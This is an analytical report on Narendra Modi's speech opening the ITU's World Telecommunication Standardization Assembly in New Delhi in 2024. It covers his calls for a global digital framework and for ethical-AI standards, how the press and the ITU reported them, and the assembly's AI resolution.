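# Narendra Modi's call for a global framework on digital technology and AI at WTSA 2024

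## What was the New Delhi assembly, and what had Modi asked for before it?

On 15 October 2024 Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, opened the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly (WTSA-24) in New Delhi. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, convenes the assembly every four years to steer its work on technical standards. Most of Modi's speech was about India's telecom record, but he also briefly asked global institutions to agree on a framework of rules for digital technology, and asked the assembly's members to write standards for ethical AI and data privacy. The possible effect of these requests depends largely on the assembly's powers, which are easy to overestimate.

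### The ITU and its standards

The ITU dates from 1865. It coordinates the world's use of radio spectrum and satellite orbits, and its standardization arm, ITU-T, develops technical standards. The ITU's members are 193 states and over 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations, according to its *India to host world conference on priorities for technology standards* (2024), a press release from the month before the assembly.

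A technical standard is a written specification that lets equipment and networks from different makers and countries work together. The numbering plan for the international telephone service, for example, is an ITU standard. Because telephone companies everywhere follow it, a number that starts with +91 reaches India from any country, whoever built the exchanges in between.

Standards can also serve a social aim. ITU and the World Health Organization already have a standard on safe listening for music players, and in 2024 ITU was preparing another for video games and esports. Such standards turn a word like "safe" into requirements that a manufacturer can build to and a laboratory can check. In ITU's *WTSA-24 snapshot report* (2024), its secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, described a similar need in AI to turn "broad principles into clear and implementable standards".

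ITU-T calls its standards Recommendations, and ITU says they have "non-mandatory status until they are adopted in national laws". More than 6,000 are in force. ITU says compliance is nevertheless high, which it credits to the standards' international reach and quality. ITU is not a neutral judge of their quality, but operators also have a commercial reason to comply, since a network that ignores the common specification may not connect to others. Under ITU's published text of the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty among its members, a reference to a Recommendation does not give it the treaty's legal status, though operators should follow the relevant ones "to the greatest extent practicable".

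A WTSA resolution, by contrast, is a decision of the assembly about ITU-T's own work, setting out what its experts should study and how. According to ITU's *World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly Proceedings* (2013), the assembly establishes the topics, and expert committees called study groups then produce Recommendations on them. The assembly's Resolution 1 also sets the procedure for approving Recommendations.

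According to *ITU International Telecommunication Union*, a guide from the British telecoms network UKTIN, the assembly sets "questions" for a study period of about four years and appoints people to chair the study groups. In each group, one or more rapporteurs take charge of each question and in effect edit the resulting Recommendations. Members supply the drafts and decide by consensus.

When the assembly passes a resolution on AI, it is giving instructions to committees. A standard may follow if the members of a study group agree on one, but it isn't binding until a country writes it into law. The New Delhi assembly adopted eight new resolutions, by ITU's count.

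### The occasion

The assembly ran from 15 to 24 October 2024 at the Bharat Mandapam convention centre in Pragati Maidan, New Delhi. Some ITU documents give the start date as 14 October, because a one-day Global Standards Symposium preceded the assembly. ITU reported 3,700 participants, 164 countries and 36 government ministers. The participant count includes people with badges for the associated ITU conferences and the trade fair next door, so it overstates the number who negotiated resolutions.

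AI was on the programme well before Modi spoke. ITU, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission held the first International AI Standards Summit alongside the assembly. In the September press release, Bogdan-Martin had named AI, the metaverse and quantum information technologies as fields where the assembly could build trust.

ITU billed the New Delhi assembly as the first of its kind in Asia. The 2012 assembly met in Dubai, but ITU groups the United Arab Emirates with the Arab States, so New Delhi was, more precisely, the first in ITU's Asia-Pacific region.

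ITU had scheduled the previous assembly for India in 2020, but the pandemic prevented it, and the assembly met in Geneva from 1 to 9 March 2022 instead, according to ITU's briefing for delegates, *World Telecommunications Standardization Assembly* (2024). On 22 March 2023, Modi opened an ITU office in Delhi with Bogdan-Martin present and announced that the city would host the next assembly in October 2024. He talked about 5G and 6G, and about technology, design and standards suited to the needs of the Global South (the world's developing countries). The official account, narendramodi.in's *PM inaugurates ITU Area Office & Innovation Center* (2023), contains no call for AI rules.

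The ceremony on 15 October 2024 also opened the eighth India Mobile Congress, the country's yearly telecom trade fair. India's Department of Telecommunications runs the fair with the Cellular Operators Association of India, and it ran in the neighbouring halls until 18 October. ITU told delegates that the organisers expected more than 150,000 visitors and over 400 exhibitors. Modi was therefore addressing both foreign standards officials and the Indian telecom industry, which probably helps explain why he spoke at such length about India's own networks at a UN standards meeting.

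### Modi's earlier calls for rules

By then Modi had been asking for international rules on AI for more than a year, and for rules on data for longer. In his keynote at the first Sydney Dialogue, an Australian technology forum, on 18 November 2021, he asked democracies to create "standards and norms for data governance" and for the movement of data across borders, and to work together on cryptocurrency, according to narendramodi.in's *India's Prime Minister Narendra Modi delivers keynote address at the Sydney Dialogue* (2021). In 2023 he extended his call to all countries and made AI its main subject.

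The phrases Modi repeated in New Delhi date from his speech on 27 August 2023 to the B20, the official business forum of the G20 group of large economies. The full text is on PMINDIA, the website of the Prime Minister's Office. He first said that cryptocurrency required "a global framework", then that AI needed a similar approach. He was worried about retraining workers, algorithmic bias and AI's effect on society, and said that business and governments had to cooperate to expand "Ethical AI". He also argued that such frameworks had precedents, because the world had set them up when aviation and finance were growing. He would use the aviation comparison again in October 2024. He asked the B20 itself only for "discussions and contemplation".

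Two weeks later, at the G20 summit in New Delhi on 10 September 2023, he proposed to heads of government "a framework for Responsible Human-Centric AI governance" that would go beyond the AI principles the group had adopted in 2019. He promised that India would send in suggestions. PMINDIA's *PM's Statement at G20 Summit Session 3* shows that he was more definite about cryptocurrency than about AI. For cryptocurrency he wanted global standards modeled on the Basel standards for bank regulation, which a committee of central banks and supervisors agrees and each country then puts into its own rules. He named no model for AI, so it is less clear what he had in mind there.

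The G20 did not take the further step either, judging by Modi's account of the summit. He said in December that the leaders' declaration had reaffirmed the existing principles and that members had reached an understanding about the risks.

Modi told a virtual G20 meeting on 22 November 2023 that India "firmly believes" in working together on "global regulation of A.I.", according to the English version in Embassy of India, Cairo's *Prime Minister's Opening remarks at the Virtual G20 Leaders' Summit* (2023). He also warned about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. "Regulation" is a stronger word than his earlier "framework", but the embassy notes that he spoke in Hindi and that the translation is approximate, so the change in wording is weak evidence of a change in his position.

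Modi made the fullest of his earlier calls on 12 December 2023, when he opened the summit of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence in New Delhi. The partnership, which India was about to chair, then had 29 member countries. Much of the speech was about what AI could do for Indian farming, health care and languages, but he also warned of deepfakes, cyberattacks, data theft, and terrorists with AI-equipped weapons. He argued that the world has agreements and protocols on other international issues and should work together in the same way on a global framework for the ethical use of AI. He said the framework would include "protocols for testing and deployment of high-risk or frontier AI tools", according to PMINDIA's *PM's address at the inauguration of GPAI Summit 2023* (2023). Frontier tools are the most capable systems of their day.

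He then asked the experts in the room how much testing an AI product should undergo before release, whether a software watermark could mark material as AI-generated, and whether auditors could sort AI tools into red, yellow and green according to their capabilities. He raised these ideas for discussion and did not write them into the framework, but they are the nearest thing to a regulatory programme in any of these speeches.

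The December speech is also the only one in which Modi mentioned anything like a deadline. He said the world should "not waste even one moment" and had to complete the framework "within a given time limit", but he did not say what the limit was or who would set it. The headline of Business Standard's *PM Modi calls for global framework for ethical use of AI* (2023), a report from the Press Trust of India (PTI) news agency, would also have fit his assembly speech ten months later.

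In 2024 the calls became shorter and vaguer. Modi told the World Governments Summit in Dubai on 14 February that a "global protocol" on AI, cryptocurrency and cybercrime was crucial. In the full text on his website, narendramodi.in, this is one item in a closing list of six, and the official summary of the speech from PMINDIA (2024) omits it. In a conversation with Bill Gates, which Modi's website published on 29 March, he said of AI that "we need to establish some Dos and don'ts", as NDTV reported. He was talking about deepfakes that might imitate his voice, and he proposed labelling such material as AI-generated and giving its source. He made no new proposal at the G7 summit in Italy on 14 June, where he recalled that India had stressed "international governance" of AI at the G20 and promised to keep working with other countries to make AI transparent, fair and secure, according to the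 text on PMINDIA.

Modi last spoke on the subject before the assembly at the UN Summit of the Future in New York on 23 September 2024, three weeks before the ceremony in New Delhi. He asked for "balanced regulation" of technology and for "global digital governance" that would uphold national sovereignty and integrity, but did not mention AI. Nor did he refer to the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation among UN members that the UN had just adopted, though it might have been a natural way to pursue what he wanted. PMINDIA (2024) gives the full speech.

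In none of these statements did Modi ask for a treaty or say which organisation should write the rules. He came closest to naming a body in September 2023, when he put his proposal to the G20's leaders, but he did not assign the work to a committee or agency. In December 2023 he drew a comparison with existing agreements and protocols, which hints at a formal arrangement but does not commit him to one. He used the words "framework", "regulation", "protocol" and "governance" with no sign that he meant different things by them. In most of the statements he mentioned AI alongside cryptocurrency and cybercrime, as one of several technologies that cross borders faster than national law can follow.

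The condition about sovereignty, which Modi had also raised in Dubai, is hard to reconcile with a demand for global rules if those rules are binding. Voluntary standards would make this easier, because each government decides whether to write an ITU-T Recommendation into law. Modi did not make that argument in any of the earlier speeches.

The October 2024 call for a global framework was therefore a repeat, and it used the same phrase. The request for standards on ethical AI was newer in one respect, because Modi made it to ITU, which writes technical standards. He had not raised AI rules when he appeared with ITU's secretary-general in March 2023, and had since raised them with business leaders, heads of government and an AI partnership.

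## What did Modi say about a global framework and about AI?

Modi spoke in Hindi with many English terms, and his website has the full transcript (narendramodi.in, 2024). The Prime Minister's Office published an English summary the same day, *PM inaugurates ITU World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly 2024 in New Delhi* (PMIndia, 2024). The summary follows the order of the speech but paraphrases most of it, and its version of the key sentence on global rules differs from what he said.

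The call for global rules takes up the eleventh of the transcript's thirteen paragraphs, not counting the salutation. That paragraph's last sentence contains the words "Ethical AI."

### India's telecom record

Modi welcomed the ITU delegates and said India had 1.2 billion mobile phone users, 950 million internet users and more than 40% of the world's real-time digital transactions. The internet figure is about right. India's telecom regulator counted 969.6 million internet subscribers at the end of June 2024, according to Nadkarni in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a column on the website of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

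He then explained why it made sense to open the assembly and the trade fair together. The assembly works on standards and proceeds by consensus, while the fair works on services and promotes connectivity. He thought a world full of conflict needed both consensus and connectivity.

The longest part of the speech was about Digital India, the government programme he had presented ten years earlier. He said it had four pillars: cheap devices, connections in every corner of the country, data within everyone's reach, and a "digital first" approach. He gave results for each. India had gone from two mobile phone factories in 2014 to more than 200. In ten years it had laid enough optical fibre to cover eight times the distance to the moon, and 5G reached almost every district two years after its launch. A gigabyte of data cost about 12 US cents, compared with 10 to 20 times as much in many other countries.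 For the last pillar, he cited India's digital identity and payment systems and offered to share with everyone the country's experience of building them.

A paragraph on women in technology followed, prompted by the assembly's Network of Women initiative. Only then did he come to global rules.

### The argument for global rules

Modi said India had raised the subject with the world during its G20 presidency and now wanted to raise it with the assembly. He described it as a global framework, and global guidelines, for digital technology. When he asked G20 leaders for a framework in September 2023, he named AI, but at the assembly he spoke of digital technology as a whole.

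Modi argued that no country can protect its citizens from cyber threats alone, because digital tools and applications do not stop at national borders. He said countries must work together and global institutions must take responsibility. The world already has a framework of rules and regulations for aviation, he said, and the digital world needs one too. The Statesman printed a nearly literal English version of these remarks, and Deccan Herald reported much the same argument in slightly different words.

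The early steps of the argument are sound. An attacker can break into the computers of a hospital in another country, and the hospital's local police cannot arrest someone abroad. This shows that countries need to cooperate, but they could do so without common rules on technology, by warning each other of attacks or helping with each other's investigations. The argument for common rules therefore depends on the comparison with aviation.

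Modi's argument is about cyber threats, not AI. Some of it would also apply to AI, since criminals can use an AI tool from anywhere to write malicious software, much as he described. But a bank's biased lending algorithm, the kind of problem he had raised with business leaders in 2023, may harm people in only one country, whose government can regulate the bank.

### Whom he asked, and for what

Modi asked global institutions for the framework but did not name any. His Hindi sentence about making "dos and don'ts" for technology has no subject, so it does not specify who would write them.

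Modi asked the assembly's members for standards that were inclusive, secure and adaptable to every future challenge. He then asked for global standards for ethical AI and data privacy that would respect the diversity of countries. These requests were closer to ITU-T's ordinary work, since its members write standards, though voluntary ones.

The two requests overlap where Modi, straight after the aviation comparison, said that the assembly would have to work more actively "for this", which in context means the framework. He then asked its members to consider how to make telecommunications safe for everyone. The official summary omits the connection and mentions only his wish for the assembly to be proactive about a secure digital ecosystem. The PTI report that NDTV carried keeps it, with Modi asking "sectoral bodies like WTSA" to take up the issue.

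Modi gave the assembly some part in the framework but did not say what part. The assembly could have ITU-T's experts write technical standards for governments to use in a later agreement, but it could not bind governments to "dos and don'ts" by passing a resolution.

### The key sentence in English

Modi's most quoted sentence is about what global institutions must now accept. The English versions differ on what that is, even within the official summary. The news report *You must create global standards for AI, data privacy for diverse needs* (Ganjoo, 2024) words the sentence slightly differently from the summary's quotation but ends it the same way.

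| Version | What institutions have to accept |
|---|---|
| narendramodi.in, Hindi transcript, translated literally | "its importance for global governance", where "its" refers to the framework and guidelines |
| Nadkarni and The Statesman | "its importance for global governance" |
| PMIndia, highlight above the summary | "importance of Global framework for digital technology, global guidelines for global governance" |
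| PMIndia, quotation in the summary | "the importance of global governance" |
| Ganjoo | "the importance of global governance" |
| NDTV, from PTI | "the importance of a rule-based framework for digital technology" |

In the Hindi, Modi said institutions should accept that rules for digital technology are important for global governance. The official summary quotes him as saying they should accept the importance of global governance itself, in a sentence that doesn't mention digital technology. This makes the request broader and emptier, since a body like the UN hardly needs persuading that global governance is important. It also makes Modi sound keener on international authority in general than he was. Three weeks earlier, at the UN, he had asked for digital governance that upheld national sovereignty.

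The error probably came from condensing Modi's remarks, because the summary correctly paraphrases him just before the quotation, saying that he urged institutions to recognise the framework's "significance for global governance". But anyone who reads only the quotation will be misled.

PTI's version keeps digital technology but adds "rule-based", which is not in the Hindi sentence. The phrase suggests something more formal than guidelines and resembles "rules-based order", a stock expression in diplomacy. It is not far from Modi's meaning, since he asked for "dos and don'ts" in the next sentence and soon after spoke of aviation's "Rules and Regulation". PTI's next sentence, outside the quotation marks, is more misleading. It explains why digital rules matter, mentioning privacy, disinformation and the accountability of large technology companies, but Modi gave none of these reasons in this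 passage.

### How far the aviation comparison holds

The world's aviation rules are based on the 1944 *Chicago Convention on International Civil Aviation*, though Modi did not name a treaty. The convention established the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 member states.

The treaty starts from the principle that each state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over its airspace. No airline can run a scheduled international service into a country without that country's permission. An aircraft has the nationality of the state that registers it, and it cannot be validly registered in two states at once.

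Suppose an aircraft registered in India flies to London. India certifies that it is airworthy and licenses its pilots. British officials may inspect the certificates when it lands, but they must recognise them if India's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. If the aircraft has a serious accident in Britain, Britain holds the inquiry, India may appoint observers, and Britain sends India the findings.

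ICAO adopts the standards, and each state promises to keep its own rules of the air as close to them as possible. A state can depart from a standard, but Article 38 of the treaty requires it to notify ICAO at once of how its rules or practices differ. This duty applies to ICAO's Standards and not to its Recommended Practices, according to *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)*, a paper that ICAO's council presented to the member states. States must also publish significant differences in an official aviation handbook, and ICAO holds operators responsible for knowing about them.

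When a state departs from a standard, ICAO has to tell all the other members, and auditors may ask whether the state can oversee aviation safely, according to Sassofia (2026), an aviation training company. If the state's requirements fall below the minimum, the treaty no longer obliges other countries to recognise its certificates, and its airlines could lose access to foreign airports. Over the high seas, where no state is sovereign, the international rules apply directly.

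This makes aviation a better precedent for Modi's proposal than he explained. Aviation combines common rules with national sovereignty, which he had said digital governance must uphold. It also offers one way for a global standard to "respect diversity" by letting countries differ, as long as they do so openly and others may respond.

An equivalent for AI would first need a treaty. In the Chicago Convention, states promised to work towards uniform rules and to report where their own rules differ, but they make no such promises about ITU-T Recommendations, which are voluntary. Governments would then have to decide what to certify. An aircraft is one object with one registration, while a company can run copies of an AI model in several countries and alter it every few weeks. Responsibility could fall on the state where the developer is based, where the computers are, or where people use the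 system. Governments would also need minimum standards that a tester could check, and a duty to investigate serious failures and share the findings.

The power to refuse entry would probably be the hardest part to copy. A country can turn away an unsafe aircraft because the aircraft has to land somewhere, but Modi's own starting point was that digital tools aren't confined by national borders. A government can order a company to withdraw an AI service, but it cannot easily stop people from running a model they have already downloaded. If refusal doesn't work, a developer or a country with low standards has much less to lose.

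Aviation rules are also a poor model for dealing with the cyber threats that Modi gave as his reason for the framework. The Chicago Convention does not apply to military, customs or police aircraft. If a digital treaty made the same exception, it would not cover attacks by armed forces. Certificates also work mainly on airlines that want to operate lawfully, so they would do little to stop a criminal who breaks into computers and would never apply for one.

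At an international session on 17 June 2026, Modi applied the comparison to AI directly, citing civil aviation and maritime transport as cases in which common global rules had benefited all countries. According to PMINDIA, he asked for common AI standards, testing frameworks, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. He did not ask for tests or sandboxes in October 2024.

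### The two Indian measures

Modi said that security could not be an afterthought. He then cited India's Data Protection Act and National Cyber Security Strategy as signs of the country's commitment to a safe digital ecosystem, although neither was fully in place.

Parliament had passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which regulates how companies and public bodies handle people's digital data, in August 2023. The government had not yet brought it into force or issued the detailed rules needed to apply it. Nadkarni described continuing press speculation about the rules. The *Economic Times* had reported in September that they would give general guidelines on how companies should manage people's consent rather than exact requirements. An association of game developers was objecting to the Act's requirement of parental consent for users under 18.

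The status of the National Cyber Security Strategy was less clear. India published a National Cyber Security Policy in 2013, and officials spent several years drafting a strategy to follow it, but the government does not appear to have published an approved version by October 2024. The Week (2024) nevertheless reported Modi as saying that India had "come up with" both measures.

Modi's claim was more careful, since a law awaiting its rules and a strategy in preparation can both show commitment. They are weaker examples for other countries to follow because India could not yet show results from either.

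### What he said about AI, and what he left open

The official summary barely mentions AI. None of the nine highlights at the top names it. Seven are about India's own record or plans, one is about the global framework, and the last is a general wish for a future that is technically strong and ethically sound. The account of the speech mentions ethical AI once, in a half-sentence that also covers data privacy. The only other mention is in the background notes, which list AI among the technologies whose standards the assembly would discuss.

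The English versions of the AI sentence also differ. PTI reported that Modi wanted standards for "ethical (use of) AI", adding the bracketed words itself, while the transcript has only "Ethical AI". A standard for ethical AI could set requirements for the system itself, such as tests for bias before its release, whereas a standard for ethical use would apply to the people and organisations that operate it. PTI may have understood Modi correctly, since he had spoken of "ethical use" in December 2023.

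The Week's version says the standards should be "adjustable with cultures", while in the Hindi Modi asks for respect for countries' diversity. "Adjustable" implies that each country could alter the standard. Respect for diversity might only require leaving some choices open, for example by prescribing how to test for bias while letting each country decide how much is acceptable. The difference also matters for data privacy. According to Nadkarni, Indian telecom leaders at the same event pressed for data localisation, which means keeping data inside the country. A global privacy standard would either allow this, forbid it or leave it unaddressed, and Modi did not indicate which he preferred.

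He did not define ethical AI either. In his next paragraph he called for technology with a human-centred dimension and said the principles of security, dignity and equity should guide the discussion. These could be the start of a definition, but he applied them to the technological revolution in general. A study group would still have to decide what an AI system must do to respect dignity.

Modi also named no risk specific to AI. Cyber threats were the only danger he described in the passage, although in 2023 he had warned of deepfakes, algorithmic bias and terrorists with AI-equipped weapons. A study group would approach each of these risks differently. Labels, for instance, might help with deepfakes but would do nothing about bias.

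Modi also did not explain how the rules would work. He gave responsibility to "global institutions" without choosing one, and he told the assembly to be more active but gave it no task. He did not say whether the "dos and don'ts" would be binding or what would happen to a country or company that broke them. He did not ask for a treaty with consequences, though his aviation comparison hints at one.

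In October 2024, Modi said the time had come for a global framework but set no date. His role as host only partly explains the lack of detail. He had good reason to be brief, and delegates would not expect him to draft their standards, but he was also opening a conference in December 2023, when he discussed testing and asked for a time limit.

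## How did the press and the ITU report the call?

Modi's sentence on AI gave reporters little detail, yet several Indian outlets made it their headline, while others left it out. Many of them relied on the same few texts: two reports each from the Indian news agencies PTI and IANS, and the official summary. Much of the difference in coverage therefore comes from which text an outlet used and what headline its editors wrote.

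### The two PTI reports

PTI's first report was online by 12:13 pm on the day of the speech, the time shown on Rediff Money's copy, *PM Modi Calls for Global Tech Ethics Framework* (2024). ETV Bharat published the same text 11 minutes later as *PM Modi Pitches for Framing Global Dos, Don'ts for Ethical Use* (2024). The report opens with Modi's "fervent pitch" for a global digital framework, with dos and don'ts for the ethical use of technology. AI comes up once, a few lines later.

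In this short report, PTI changed Modi's meaning in two places. He had asked for dos and don'ts for technology and, separately, for standards on ethical AI, but PTI moved the word "ethical" from the second request to the first. It also wrote that he wanted ethical use of AI with security, dignity and equity at the centre, although he had applied those principles to the discussions as a whole. PTI left out cyber threats, the only reason he gave for needing a framework. Readers of this version would have thought he was mainly worried about ethics.

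PTI's longer report puts ethical AI in the first sentence, next to the global framework. Outlook Business ran it as *PM Modi Pitches for Global Digital Rules, Ethical AI*, Daily Excelsior ran it as *PM pitches for global digital rules, ethical AI*, and NDTV (2024) published it from a syndicated feed. None of the three shows a publication time, but the longer report is almost certainly later than the short one, because it includes whole sentences from the official summary and ends with nearly unchanged paragraphs from the short report.

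PTI combined these pieces without removing the overlaps. The end of the speech, including Modi's one sentence on AI, appears twice, first in the summary's words and then in PTI's own translation. The opening sentence also mentions AI, for a total of three mentions. On 16 October, The Pioneer's *PM Modi advocates ethical global digital framework* (2024) still used the short early report instead of the longer one.

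The longer report also contains two explanations by PTI that are easy to mistake for Modi's, because they appear without attribution among sentences attributed to him. One is the sentence on disinformation and technology companies, which also says that trade depends on data moving between countries. The other describes what aviation regulations do.

The aviation line is harmless, but the other one adds a trade argument that Modi did not make in the passage. Some of PTI's wording also appears in Business Today's *PM Modi Calls For Global Framework On Digital Technology And Ethical AI* (2024), the text of a video item from 16 October. It has Modi asking for "rule-based" governance and includes a shortened form of the aviation explanation. The text is probably a condensed version of PTI's longer report.

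### Who led with AI, and who left it out

Business Today had covered the speech differently the day before. *Technology is now reaching every household* (Dixit, 2024), published at 12:07 pm, began with India's digital progress and followed the order of the speech through phones, optical fibre, data prices and women in technology. It mentioned the global framework late, and ethical AI only in part of a sentence near the end. Of all these reports, it is one of the closest to the speech in how much space it gives each topic.

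Neither IANS report mentioned AI. The first, *PM Modi inaugurates 8th ITU-WTSA, highlights India's telecom revolution*, correctly connects the framework with cyber threats. The second turns the three principles of security, dignity and equity into requirements for telecom standards. The Morung Express' *Global telecom standards should ensure security, dignity and equity* (2024) has the report's full text. Lokmat Times' *Global telecom standards should ensure security, dignity and equity* (2024) was online by 13:55, less than two hours after PTI had tied the same three words to AI. Modi's wording was loose enough to allow the IANS reading, since he spoke of the principles just after saying that today's standards would set the direction of the future.

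Three outlets put AI and data privacy in the headline. Ganjoo (2024), in *You must create global standards for AI, data privacy*, borrowed PTI's early opening and left the AI quotation for the last paragraph. The Week did much the same in *PM Modi calls for creating ethical AI and data privacy rules* (2024), which begins with inclusivity and stays on that theme almost to the end, where the line about different cultures appears. The word "rules" in its headline is also too strong, because Modi had asked for standards on AI.

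Patrika's *PM Modi calls for global standards for AI and data privacy* (2024) is the only one of the three that also opens with AI. Its second sentence wrongly says Modi asked industry leaders, innovators and startups to create the standard, though it later correctly says he asked the assembly. The difference matters because a standard that startups agree among themselves is not one approved by a UN agency. Patrika may have made the mistake because it treated the speech as the opening of the trade fair. Dixit made a similar mistake, writing that Modi encouraged other countries to develop the standards.

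Deccan Chronicle's headline, *PM Modi Calls for Global Rules for Ethical AI* (2024), is the least faithful to the speech. It combines the rules from one of Modi's two requests with the AI from the other, which makes a proposal he did not make. The article itself mostly follows the official summary and keeps the two requests separate.

Other reporters concentrated on the framework. Keshri's *Modi pitches for global set of Dos and Don'ts for technology* and Gupta's *PM Modi called for global framework on digital tech* (2024) both explained the aviation comparison without mentioning AI. The Statesman (2024) began with global guidelines for digital technology and gave AI one clause. Hindustan Times' *India’s telecom story case study for the world* (2024) was about India's own record, and the one-line summary published with the headline mentions global frameworks but not AI.

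| Report | Subject of the headline | Where AI appears in the text |
|---|---|---|
| ETV Bharat (PTI, early) | Dos and don'ts for ethical use of technology | One sentence, about a third of the way in |
| Outlook Business (PTI, longer) | Global digital rules and ethical AI | First sentence and two later ones |
| IANS, first report | India's telecom revolution | Nowhere |
| The Morung Express (IANS, second report) | Security, dignity and equity in telecom standards | Nowhere |
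| Dixit | Technology reaching every household | One clause near the end |
| Business Today, video item | Global framework and ethical AI | First sentence and one near the end |
| Ganjoo | Standards for AI and data privacy | Last paragraph |
| The Week | Ethical AI and data privacy rules | Last paragraph |
| Patrika | Standards for AI and data privacy | First sentence and several later ones |
| Deccan Chronicle | Global rules for ethical AI | First sentence and one later clause |
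| Keshri | Dos and don'ts for technology | Nowhere |
| Gupta | Global framework on digital technology | Nowhere |

Foreign coverage seems to have been thin. The Cuban agency Prensa Latina published a short item, *India reaffirms commitment to global technological progress* (2024), which covers the framework and cyber threats but not AI. A search found no Reuters report.

### The ITU and the Vatican

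The ITU gave AI more prominence than Modi had. Its opening release, as listed in ITU's *Press releases* (2024), had a subtitle about calls for "consensus, ethical artificial intelligence and universal connectivity". The trade site Electronics Media reprinted the text as *WTSA-24* (2024), which presents these and digital inclusion as the themes of the whole ceremony. The release quotes Modi on bringing standards and services together and on security, dignity and equity, but not on AI.

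That wording was fair, because Modi was not the only speaker to raise the subject. Bogdan-Martin also talked about the ethical use of AI, according to PMIndia's *Industry leaders laud PM’s leadership at International Telecommunication Union* (2024).

In its closing release, *New global agreements on AI, metaverse and sustainability* (2024), the ITU credited the same four themes to Modi himself, saying that he opened the event with an emphasis on universal connectivity, ethical AI, consensus decisions and digital inclusion. All four occur in his speech, but "emphasis" overstates his treatment of AI, which he mentioned in a single sentence along with data privacy.

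Neither release mentions the global framework, the dos and don'ts or cyber threats. The ITU publicised only the smaller request, which fell within its own field. It may have preferred not to advertise a call for global rules on technology, because it had an AI summit to promote that week and its members disagree about how far its responsibilities should extend.

Vatican City State, an ITU member, sent a delegation led by Sister Raffaella Petrini, the secretary general of its government. Vatican City State's *Inauguration of the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly (WTSA-24)* (2024) reports that Modi called, amid growing concern over AI, for a framework to guide the ethical use of technology, a phrase much like PTI's early one. Modi expressed no such concern in that passage. The article's subheading is about ethical guidelines for AI, but the text never reports that he asked for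 AI standards.

The Vatican's report on the closing session also mentions AI ethics in its subheading. It describes a request to strengthen the ITU's mandate to "impose" international standards for ethical AI, a power the ITU doesn't have.

### Reactions

The Prime Minister's Office published a page of praise on the same day. It wrote at the top that industry leaders had highlighted Modi's emphasis on a global framework for digital governance, but none of the three businessmen it quotes or paraphrases mentions global rules. Akash Ambani, the chairman of the telecom company Reliance Jio, talked about India's data market and the promise of AI. Sunil Bharti Mittal, the founder of its rival Bharti Airtel, talked about making equipment in India and about satellites. Kumar Mangalam Birla, the chairman of the Aditya Birla Group, came closest to Modi's concerns when he raised spam and fraud, but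 he presented them as a matter for the Indian regulator and industry.

Only Bogdan-Martin referred to global digital governance. She recalled Modi's emphasis on it just after describing the UN summit in New York, where he had used that phrase, so she was probably not responding to his new speech.

The businessmen's views on regulation concerned national policy. Ghosh (2024) reports in *IMC 2024* that Mittal argued satellite companies serving cities should buy licences and spectrum as phone companies do. Ambani urged the government to update its data centre policy so that Indian data stays in the country, which he said would help AI to develop there. This was presumably the push for data localisation that Nadkarni noted.

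Data localisation and a global privacy standard can coexist. The standard can specify how companies must protect medical records, for example by encrypting them and limiting who may open them, and let each country decide where companies store them. India could adopt such a standard and still require an Indian hospital to store its records on servers in India.

Still, Ambani's call for local data storage is in tension with Modi's call for a common standard. One benefit of a common standard is that governments can let data leave the country knowing it will have the same protection elsewhere. If every government insists on local storage, a company operating in 30 countries needs servers in all of them, and the standard saves it much less. PTI's added line about trade depending on international data flows is in effect an argument against Ambani's proposal. Local storage also doesn't address Modi's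 point that cyber threats cross borders. Ambani's case was more about industry than security, and his company, Jio, stood to gain because it was building AI infrastructure in India and planned to sell AI services there.

Nadkarni also read the speech as a sign of where India's own policy was heading. The speech gives limited support for that reading, because Modi was asking international bodies to act. Her own column also quotes his technology minister objecting to heavy regulation of AI ten days before the speech.

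A search found no comment on the speech from MediaNama, an Indian technology news site, or the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group. The nearest thing to criticism is about the assembly, in *Internet fragmentation risks averted (for now)*, which Canales and Kumar (2024) wrote for Global Partners Digital, a civil-society group that attended. They had worried beforehand that an ITU role in AI would duplicate other bodies' standards and move decisions into closed talks between governments. They also saw India and China as increasingly using ITU-T to promote national standards.

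They do not discuss Modi, but their worry applies to his request. An ITU standard on ethical AI would come from a body where governments have more say than in many other standards organisations, and governments interpret "ethical" very differently. Their charge against India is harder to assess, because they give no example of an Indian standard.

### How far the headlines misled

Six of the twelve reports in the table have AI in their headlines. Someone who saw only those six would have thought the speech was largely about AI, but Modi gave it one sentence, near the end of a long account of India's telecom industry. They would probably also have thought that AI alarmed him and, from the Deccan Chronicle, that he wanted global rules for it. The official publicity would have corrected this impression. The listing around *Industry leaders hail PM Modi’s bold vision for a Digital India* (2024)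 on Modi's own website, narendramodi.in, introduces the speech with India's telecom reforms and does not mention AI.

After the event, the India Mobile Congress trade fair issued a press release, *PM Narendra Modi Calls for India's Leadership in 6G, Ethical AI* (2024), which recasts Modi's request for global standards as a call for Indian leadership. By the organisers' count, 750 of the 900 or so uses of technology on show involved AI, so they had an obvious stake in the subject.

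The other six headlines give a better idea of the speech as a whole, but four of those six reports never mention AI, so they leave out Modi's request for AI standards.

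## What did the assembly and India's government do about AI rules?

Before it closed on 24 October 2024, the assembly adopted Resolution 101, on AI. In it, the assembly told ITU-T's study groups to continue applying AI to telecommunications, but did not ask them for a standard on ethical AI. The Asia-Pacific countries, including India, had submitted a draft more than three weeks before Modi spoke, so the resolution did not originate with his speech.

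### Resolution 101, clause by clause

As background, ITU's *Resolution 101* (2024) cites two UN General Assembly resolutions on AI and ITU's own Resolution 214, which member states adopted in Bucharest in 2022 to cover AI for the whole organisation. It recognises a need for global dialogue about AI's role in telecommunications, "including aspects of trustworthiness", and notes that many other bodies are already writing AI standards.

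The study groups then get two instructions. The first is to "continue work on applying AI" to telecommunications when they write Recommendations, guidelines and assessment procedures. The examples include running networks, saving energy, reliability, security and the Internet of Things (everyday objects with network connections). The second is to review existing AI Recommendations periodically and update them. Both instructions cover AI only in relation to telecommunications and information and communication technologies (ICTs), and neither sets a deadline or requires a particular new standard.

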